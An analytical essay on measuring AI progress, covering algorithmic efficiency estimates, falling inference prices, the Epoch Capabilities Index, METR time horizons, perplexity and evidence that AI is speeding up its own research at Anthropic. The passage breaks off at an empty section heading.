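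Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Over the same period, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold. This increase was enough to explain the whole improvement in the top score, so the rapid efficiency gains among small models had done little to raise it.

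Catch-up rates also depend on how efficiently the first model was trained. By Ho's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, over a year. But the gap arose because xAI used far more compute than a more efficient developer needed, not because algorithms improved that much in a month. For similar reasons, one capability level in MIRI's analysis gives a rate of 30,000x a year, so the median of 16x is a better summary than the weighted average.

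Developers differ widely in efficiency even at the same date. Mertens and colleagues estimate that small developers need 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same performance. Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at the same time. Ho, its lead author, cites a critique by Parker Whitfill that, given this assumption, the true rate of improvement might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated.

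### Distillation and better data

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the student's compute, which can exaggerate efficiency gains. If a teacher takes 10^25 FLOP to train and its student takes 10^23, the apparent gain is 100x, but producing the student required training the teacher first.

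Estimates of how quickly later developers catch up should count distillation, because those developers can learn from existing models. But distillation doesn't help a developer reach a new capability if no model can yet serve as the teacher. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore excluded models they knew to be distilled, though developers often don't say which models are.

Better training text may matter more than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever gains compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han's experiment supports him, at least for small models. Between 2019 and 2025, newer text improved efficiency by 12x and newer recipes by 3.7x. The early text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the latest was chosen by a classifier trained to select the most useful pages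 from a much larger web crawl.

Newer text and recipes together gave a gain of only about 15x, less than the 44x from multiplying their separate gains. Patel and Han also expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Most of the later collections are subsets of the same crawl, so developers can't keep improving them by selection alone. Patel and Han's experiment didn't test AI-written text, which might extend the supply.

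### Gains that appear only at large scale

A fixed yearly rate assumes that an innovation saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it began to replace in 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9x less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29x less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, they estimated an advantage of 352x.

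The team identified one other gain that grew with scale. In 2022 developers learned that their models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and correcting this gave another 3.7x at 2023 scale. The other innovations contributed 2.6x. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360x, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. For a small model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20x, less than the gain from better hardware.

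This result means that the measured rate of progress depends on the reference design. If developers trained ever larger models of one modern design and invented nothing new, the models' efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the advantage would stay at 2x, so the same models would show no progress.

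So part of the measured growth in efficiency comes from growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which capability would eventually stop rising if compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became.

The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but limited. Ho notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, about ten thousand times less than the 2023 models to which the team extrapolated. The total efficiency gain is also still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x implied by the 2024 study, and better data may explain some of the difference. Scale dependence explains the most recent progress less well, since capability kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data are a more likely reason for that improvement.

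### How much is left without scale and data?

Steven Byrnes is more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from a well-tuned Transformer, have raised training efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the 2024 estimate of 3x mostly to the growing advantage of Transformers at larger scales.

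Byrnes also doubts Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year because he suspects it counts some gains twice. For example, a company's utilisation might drop from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then restored utilisation to 60%, they could call this a 1.5x efficiency gain, but an outsider who had assumed 60% utilisation for the new chips would already have counted that gain as growth in compute.

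As a check, Byrnes compares OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 with nanochat, a recent model of similar ability. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, roughly 600x less over seven years. He guesses that hardware accounts for 6x, better data for 8x, learning algorithms for 5x and engineering optimisations for 2.5x. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100x, or 1.9x a year. Excluding data as well, it is 12.5x, or 1.4x a year. Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models, and the comparison can't measure gains that appear only at large scale.

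Several readers objected. One listed 15 innovations in recent Chinese models that the ablation experiments had not covered, including a training procedure called Muon, which he credited with a gain of about 2x on its own. A member of the ablation team replied that the study covered only innovations up to the first half of 2023. Byrnes first put the gain beyond the Transformer at 3–5x, then raised it to 10x after such comments. Another reader argued that reinforcement learning should count as efficiency because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it. Byrnes considers such techniques important but puts them in a separate category. A third reader pointed out that the 2024 study included many models of different sizes from the same years, which should help separate the effects of time and compute, but conceded that time and compute rise together so closely that the results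 are very noisy.

Ho accepts much of the argument about scale and data but still guesses that efficiency grows about 10x a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He finds this figure awkward because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two designs look fairly similar.

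Byrnes's low figure is a reasonable estimate of how much core algorithms have improved. It is too low for forecasting what developers can achieve with a given amount of training compute, because they also benefit from better data and post-training. Ho estimates that early reasoning models alone brought a roughly 10x gain on some benchmarks, although they use more compute to answer each question.

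### Prices as a second measure

Outsiders rarely know how much compute a company used to train a commercial model, but they can see what the company charges for it. Prices mainly reflect the cost of running a finished model, so they measure the efficiency of running models rather than training them. Prices also include profit margins and hardware costs.

The simplest measure is the price per token. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for the far more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates a 600-fold decline, or about 4x a year. The median price fell at a similar rate, from around $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But customers buy a changing mix of models, so these figures don't show how much cheaper a given capability became.

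Estimates of how fast prices fall at a fixed level of performance vary widely with the method. Stanford's AI Index reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on one benchmark fell more than 280-fold in two years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns against comparing that figure with estimates of training efficiency. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead uses an index that covers the whole market for text and code. It found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, making a given capability 1.7x cheaper each year. The estimate ranged from 29% to 59% a year depending on the treatment of measurement error.

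The price decline Zhu found came almost entirely from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, since companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Prices fall much faster for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model than in an index of the whole market, which also includes expensive models. The rate of decline also depends on the capability level. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on a set of hard science questions fell 31x a year, compared with only 1.7x for the lowest band.

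The price per completed task also depends on how many tokens a model uses:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

Suppose one model charges $10 per million tokens and solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, which costs 2 cents. A newer model charges $5 per million but uses 10,000 tokens to reason through the same problem, which costs 5 cents. The price per task has risen 2.5-fold even though the price per token has halved.

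| What the series tracks | Change per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median price per token | about 4x cheaper | 2023–2026 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Price per token, adjusted for quality across the market | 1.7x cheaper | January 2025–July 2026 | Zhu |
| Cost of running a benchmark, cheapest models for a given score | 5x–10x cheaper | April 2024–November 2025 | Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues |
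| Cost of running a benchmark, most capable models | 3x–18x dearer | April 2024–November 2025 | Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues |

Emberson and Roodman estimated that the lowest cost of completing a task had fallen about 13x a year since 2023. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted decline in cost per task, but his data are too weak to contradict their estimate. His token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which he applied to all earlier months, and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data.

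Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues isolated algorithmic efficiency by using the prices of models that anyone can download and run, because competition between hosts leaves little room for profit. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that the efficiency of running models improves about 3x a year. The estimate for training is also 3x, but this is probably a coincidence. Byrnes attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers can use them to train ever smaller models that reach the same score.

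### What outsiders can infer from each series

Catch-up rates help estimate how soon a less wealthy developer could train a model that matches today's best. They are easiest to measure on openly released models, because their developers often publish the number of parameters and training tokens. A rate of 10x or more is plausible for the first year or two after a capability appears, but applying that rate to the frontier would greatly overstate progress.

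A defensible central assumption for frontier pretraining is 3x a year, and post-training may raise the total considerably. An analyst should also run projections at 2x and 10x. The rate depends on continued growth in compute. If investment stopped, multiplying the old efficiency rate by the gains from cheaper hardware would probably overstate growth in effective compute, because efficiency gains that appear only in larger training runs would also slow. The 1.4x to 1.9x a year found in small-scale comparisons is a rough guide to the rate that might remain, though it leaves out most post-training.

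A falling price per token is weak evidence about capability unless the analyst adjusts for quality, and even then a price war may be the cause. The cost per completed task is the best guide to adoption, because customers care about the total cost. If the best models score higher but also cost more to run, developers are getting part of the progress by using more computation. On the hard science questions, about half the measured improvement disappeared when Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant.

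Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because the index moves in steps when important models appear. Half of its total decline occurred in two months of 2025.

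## Do the inputs predict what AI systems can do?

Growth in computing power and efficiency has predicted broad scores of AI capability fairly well, but not when models would gain a particular ability, such as solving open problems in mathematics. Forecasters use three measures to connect the inputs with real-world effects: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

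### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale

A benchmark can compare only those models for which it is neither too easy nor too hard. GPT-2 was clearly better than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

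where s, the slope, measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model P scores 50% on it, so P's ability is 0. Model Q scores 88%, which implies an ability of 2. Q also scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. Model R takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its ability at 4. P and R have no benchmark in common, but Q's results put them on the same scale, and the formula predicts that R would score 98% on the easier benchmark.

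Real scores never fit this neatly. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with a rough guess for every ability, difficulty and slope, then adjusts them all until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

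This calculation uses no information about dates or compute. Even so, the estimated ability of the best models rose steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That makes it possible to check whether the inputs predict the index. By the team's estimate from a few Llama models, each unit increase in the natural log of training compute adds 0.168 to the score. If effective compute grows 15x a year, as in the earlier example, the score should rise by

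0.168 × ln 15 ≈ 0.45 units a year

This is at the bottom of the measured range. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because using one generation of Llama at a time gives values from 0.27 to 0.58.

The index has also stayed close to its trend since the paper appeared. Epoch AI publishes it on a different scale, on which GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*). The trend of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year on that scale. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for that model, a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in thirteen months. That is somewhat faster than the central forecast and slightly above the top of its range.

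A single score hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a software benchmark than expected from their overall ability and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The index is therefore better for following the whole field than for judging whether one developer's model suits a given job.

### How METR measures the time horizon

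METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that starts with people. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, most of them in software. It then has an AI agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ horizon)^k)

The formula gives 50% when the human time equals the horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values that best match the agent's successes and failures. With a horizon of 16 hours and k = 1, the curve gives:

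| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 50 minutes | 95% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

The example resembles Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works, so an agent may finish a 16-hour task in much less time.

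In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard. He points out that a graph of 50% horizons gives little information about reliability, and that nobody has comparable data for 95% or 99%. He is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean anyone can safely delegate a 16-hour task. In the example, a user who needed 99% reliability could delegate only ten minutes of work. But if k stays constant, the horizons at every success rate double at the same pace, so a stricter standard delays each milestone without changing the growth rate.

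The horizons of the best models are also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find where an agent starts to fail, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks available.

In January 2026 METR expanded its suite of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. With the new suite, METR (2026) cut its time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. METR concluded that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

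*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, tested how errors in the human times would affect METR's results. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed, which makes some tasks look quicker than they are. Counting the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR underestimates all human times by the same factor, it underestimates every horizon by that factor, and the growth rate stays the same.

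ErnestScribbler could not test for one important bias. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. Recent models' horizons would then be too low compared with those of older models, and true growth would be faster than the graph shows. So outsiders can trust the growth rate more than any single horizon, but they can't rule out an error in either.

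### METR's update of 20 November 2026

METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. That doubling time is between METR's January figures of 2.9 months for models since 2024 and 4.3 months for models since 2023, so the update does not clearly show a change in pace.

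The ECI suggests nearly the same rate. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the index. At the recent pace of 16 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.8 months. The two measures aren't independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested, but the pattern also held on METR's new tasks, where it could have failed.

Models did worse where success depends on judgement. In one test, they designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. These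 statements can both be true if a design can pass the bar without being useful to METR, and they suggest improvement from a low level. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check each answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore good evidence about work with checkable results, but nobody has a comparable growth rate for work that depends on judgement.

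### What perplexity measures

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well it does this on held-out text, meaning text that was not in its training data, so the model can't succeed by memorising it. In its logarithmic form,

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

If a model gave probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to the three tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity would be (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) ÷ 3 = 1.03. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0. In pretraining, the first and usually longest part of training, researchers call this number the loss and train the model to lower it on a huge collection of text.

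On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its internal perplexity series in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He calls perplexity the company's main measure of pretraining progress. The figures come from OpenAI's own codebase, so they measure how well the models predict code, not ordinary prose. Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data, with OpenAI's permission.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the right token |
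|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that produced new mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The last column is e^(−log-perplexity), assuming natural logarithms. Small changes in prediction have thus accompanied very large changes in what models can do.

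### Why perplexity missed almost three years of progress

Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. By Lee's figures, the time horizon rose roughly 90-fold between those two models, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. The improvement came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which perplexity doesn't capture. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without improving its perplexity.

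An analyst who followed only this series in 2025 would have concluded that progress at OpenAI had stalled. Training compute was misleading that year for the same reason. A flat perplexity series is therefore weak evidence that capability has stopped rising.

A fall in perplexity is more informative, because better pretraining gives later training more to build on. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. The first, o1, came out 21 months after GPT-4. New capabilities can therefore appear long after the pretraining that made them possible, and the delay varies because it depends on when someone works out how to use what the model has learned.

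Perplexity has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Judging from a single earlier case, capability should keep rising for some time even if perplexity levels off, if developers can add similar post-training gains to this stronger base model.

Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Even a perfect model could not reach zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only a quarter if it were 0.3.

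Comparisons between developers are harder still, because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, which raises its perplexity even if it predicts the text equally well overall. MAI-2 Base uses the same tokens as OpenAI's models, so its score can be compared with theirs, and Microsoft says it is close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. For other developers, Microsoft suggests dividing the total error by the text's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokens, though developers would still need to test on the same held-out text.

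OpenAI's GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the published series doesn't correct for this, it may hide some improvement during the flat period. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that there was little held-out data. Other tests also show the large gap in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the evidence for that gap doesn't depend on this dispute.

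### What would happen to the time horizon if compute slowed?

The earlier sections gave reasons to expect slower growth in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of what that would do to capability. It starts with two assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves only through experiments that use compute:

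yearly growth of efficiency = constant × (compute for experiments)^λ ÷ efficiency^β

Here λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

Suppose compute for experiments grows steadily. More experiments push the growth of efficiency up, while harder ideas push it down. The growth rate settles where the two effects balance, at λ/β times the growth rate of compute for experiments. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by e%, and developers always divide compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, then

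growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates, measured in doublings per year, which implies that e was constant too. If e stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, suppose compute grows 4x a year (two doublings) and the horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth slows to 2x a year (one doubling), the horizon will double every fourteen months.

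The team tested the claim that e is constant on two families of openly released models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. After allowing for different starting levels, a straight line with the same slope for every model family and benchmark explained 91% of the remaining variation in log horizon. Correcting for models that had too much or too little training text for their size raised this to 95%. The researchers don't regard the result as decisive, because the sample is small, they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

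They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model with a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% horizon of one month, the delay would be seven years. Harder targets, such as the 80% horizon, are delayed more because they need more doublings after the slowdown, when each doubling takes longer.

Recent data cast doubt on these dates. The team extended a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months. If it instead doubles every 3.6 months from 16 hours, it reaches a working month, about 167 hours, in one year, well before the projected slowdown. The model remains relevant to later targets, such as projects that take several years.

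The faster trend is also a problem for the model. In the period it covers, compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so a horizon that grows tenfold a year should require research compute to grow about tenfold too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew only about 4x a year from 2023 to 2025. Developers must have found another way to lengthen horizons, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. Compute growth still matters, but the ratio between the two rates has changed, so an analyst who assumes a fixed ratio will misjudge the delay.

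The model also assumes that researchers' labour never limits progress. An appendix adds labour as a second input to discovery, and the result stays the same if labour and compute slow together. But if AI systems supplied much more research labour, efficiency could keep improving while compute growth slowed, and the delays would be shorter. The main model excludes this possibility by assumption, so it can't be evidence against it.

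### Steady scores and unpredictable abilities

Individual abilities may arrive irregularly even though the ECI grows regularly. Scores on a single benchmark often stay near zero for a long time, then climb quickly and level off near the maximum. If 38 benchmarks climb at different times, their combined index can rise steadily even when nobody could have predicted when any one of them would climb.

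Those dates are hard to predict because, under the ECI formula, an analyst needs to know a benchmark's difficulty to forecast when models will reach 50% on it. While every model scores near zero, the analyst can tell that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make forecasts of success on them too late. The index also can't be used to predict when models will gain an ability that no benchmark tests.

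Mathematics at OpenAI is a recent example. The company had given its models open problems for more than a year before a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce important results. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at that level. He expects the next group of major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

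The example doesn't show that lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics either. Mowshowitz notes that the two are correlated in practice, but that everything about these models improves over time. OpenAI has not published results for the same post-training applied to a weaker base model, which would help separate the causes.

Translating an aggregate forecast into tasks can also turn small errors into large ones. Ho and colleagues extended their trend three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon. The central estimate was 17 weeks, but the 95% interval ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a more than elevenfold range. The estimate also doesn't establish whether a model could do a specific 17-week project.

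### Do benchmark tasks tell us about real work?

The sharpest criticism of METR's graph is Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. Its two main objections are that the tasks are unlike real work and that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

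| Criticism | Limits that METR has stated | What the November update adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks are artificial | A computer scores every task; agents don't deal with other agents; resources are seldom scarce; mistakes rarely have a cost | More open-ended tasks, and some that people score |
| The human sample is small and biased | In January, METR had measured times for only 5 of 31 long tasks | Longer tasks, again with estimated human times |

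METR had itself published the limits in the middle column, and Witkin credits it for being open about the artificial tasks, though less so about the human sample. The new tasks address part of his first objection, and their results partly support him, since models did worse when success depended on judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has also questioned how far benchmarks reflect real use, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. The second objection remains largely unanswered because measuring human times gets more expensive as tasks get longer, and a single attempt can occupy a skilled person for several weeks.

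METR's time horizons closely match other measures of AI ability. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores explained 85% of the variation in log time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This shows that the time horizon doesn't just reflect peculiarities of METR's tasks. The match is much weaker evidence about real work, because most benchmarks share the features Witkin criticises: clear instructions, a self-contained problem and an answer that is easy to check. If AI improves faster on such tasks than on others, all these measures will match one another and overstate progress at work.

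Results from inside AI companies suggest that horizons inferred from the ECI overstate how capable AI systems are. Naam calculates that the inferred 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own research tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Part of the gap exists because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code may work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the inferred horizons three or four times too long. But AI is also improving on the companies' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

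Witkin's conclusion is therefore too strong. The graph is useful evidence of how fast AI is improving at well-defined software tasks, and a sustained slowdown there would matter to any forecast. But a 16-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do two days of an employee's work.

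## Is AI speeding up its own development, and can outsiders tell?

Money, chips and human researchers can explain slow or steady progress, but chip supply grows too slowly to sustain the fastest scenarios. Those scenarios also require AI systems to do so much of the research that each generation speeds up work on the next. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is now speeding up its own development, and METR thinks this is the main reason progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. That does not show whether the process could sustain itself, and outsiders can check only a small part of the evidence.

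### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and all other outside inputs stopped growing. Even if AI automated every research job, progress would slow if ideas became harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, companies have had to keep increasing research effort just to hold growth steady.

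The outcome depends on a loop with three links. More capable AI adds to research effort, more effort improves algorithmic efficiency, and better efficiency produces more capable AI. If the Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability, then

loop strength = return to research × research productivity gained per index point × index points gained per unit of ln(efficiency)

The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research, the index points added per unit of ln(efficiency), and the rise in the log of research productivity per index point. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both in logarithms. If efficiency grows 3x a year while effort doubles, the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. The Llama comparison by Ho and colleagues implies that each unit of ln(efficiency) adds about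 4 index points. With these values, the product reaches 1 if each index point raises the log of research productivity by 1 ÷ (1.6 × 4) = 0.16, which is a productivity gain of about 17%.

The paper's calibration puts this threshold at 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, it estimates that each point has raised productivity by around 9% since coding agents appeared, though this figure has been rising. By this estimate, the loop is about 60% as strong as the threshold requires (9 ÷ 15).

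A loop weaker than 1 can still speed up progress considerably. At a strength of 0.6, an initial improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one of 0.36, and so on, and together they add up to 2.5 times the original. If the loop's strength stays constant and outside inputs keep growing as before, the pace of progress is eventually multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − loop strength)

A feedback strength of 0.5 doubles the pace of progress, but the sum becomes infinite only at a strength of 1. A doubling in pace therefore suggests that the feedback loop may be strong, but doesn't show that it is self-sustaining.

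The 9% estimate is weak because it relies on what engineers report. At that rate, a year's gain of 16 index points would make researchers four times as productive. If they actually became only twice as productive, each point would add just 4.4%, and the loop's strength would be about 0.3.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its peak speed, AI can at most double its efficiency, and then this source of progress ends. The paper calls such episodes growth spurts. It also describes narrow acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at optimising algorithms and other tasks with checkable answers but much more slowly at the broader skills that would transform the economy.

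### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes their conclusions, published on 5 November, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

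Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the capability index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Any speedup from 1.3 to 3 is consistent with a feedback loop whose strength is below 1.

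Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change. The estimate includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's previous public estimate, which did not include the newest models, was 1.7x. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Claude Mythos. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

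The finding surprised METR's team, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose effective compute used to grow 15x a year, with 5x from training compute and 3x from efficiency. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace requires growth of 15², or 225x a year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so efficiency would have to grow 45x a year instead of 3x. Anthropic may have achieved something like this through reinforcement learning, but such training could also raise scores on checkable tasks more than it raises general capability.

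METR says the index may have overestimated the acceleration partly because it focuses on checkable tasks. Another reason is that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had been gaining 10 points a year while the best models in the industry gained 14, a 1.9-fold increase would bring it to 19 points a year, only about a third above the industry's pace. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* also attributes much of the acceleration in public data to Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

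OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, progress has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures cover different periods and models, but the gap between them makes it risky to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

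METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. It also reports that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

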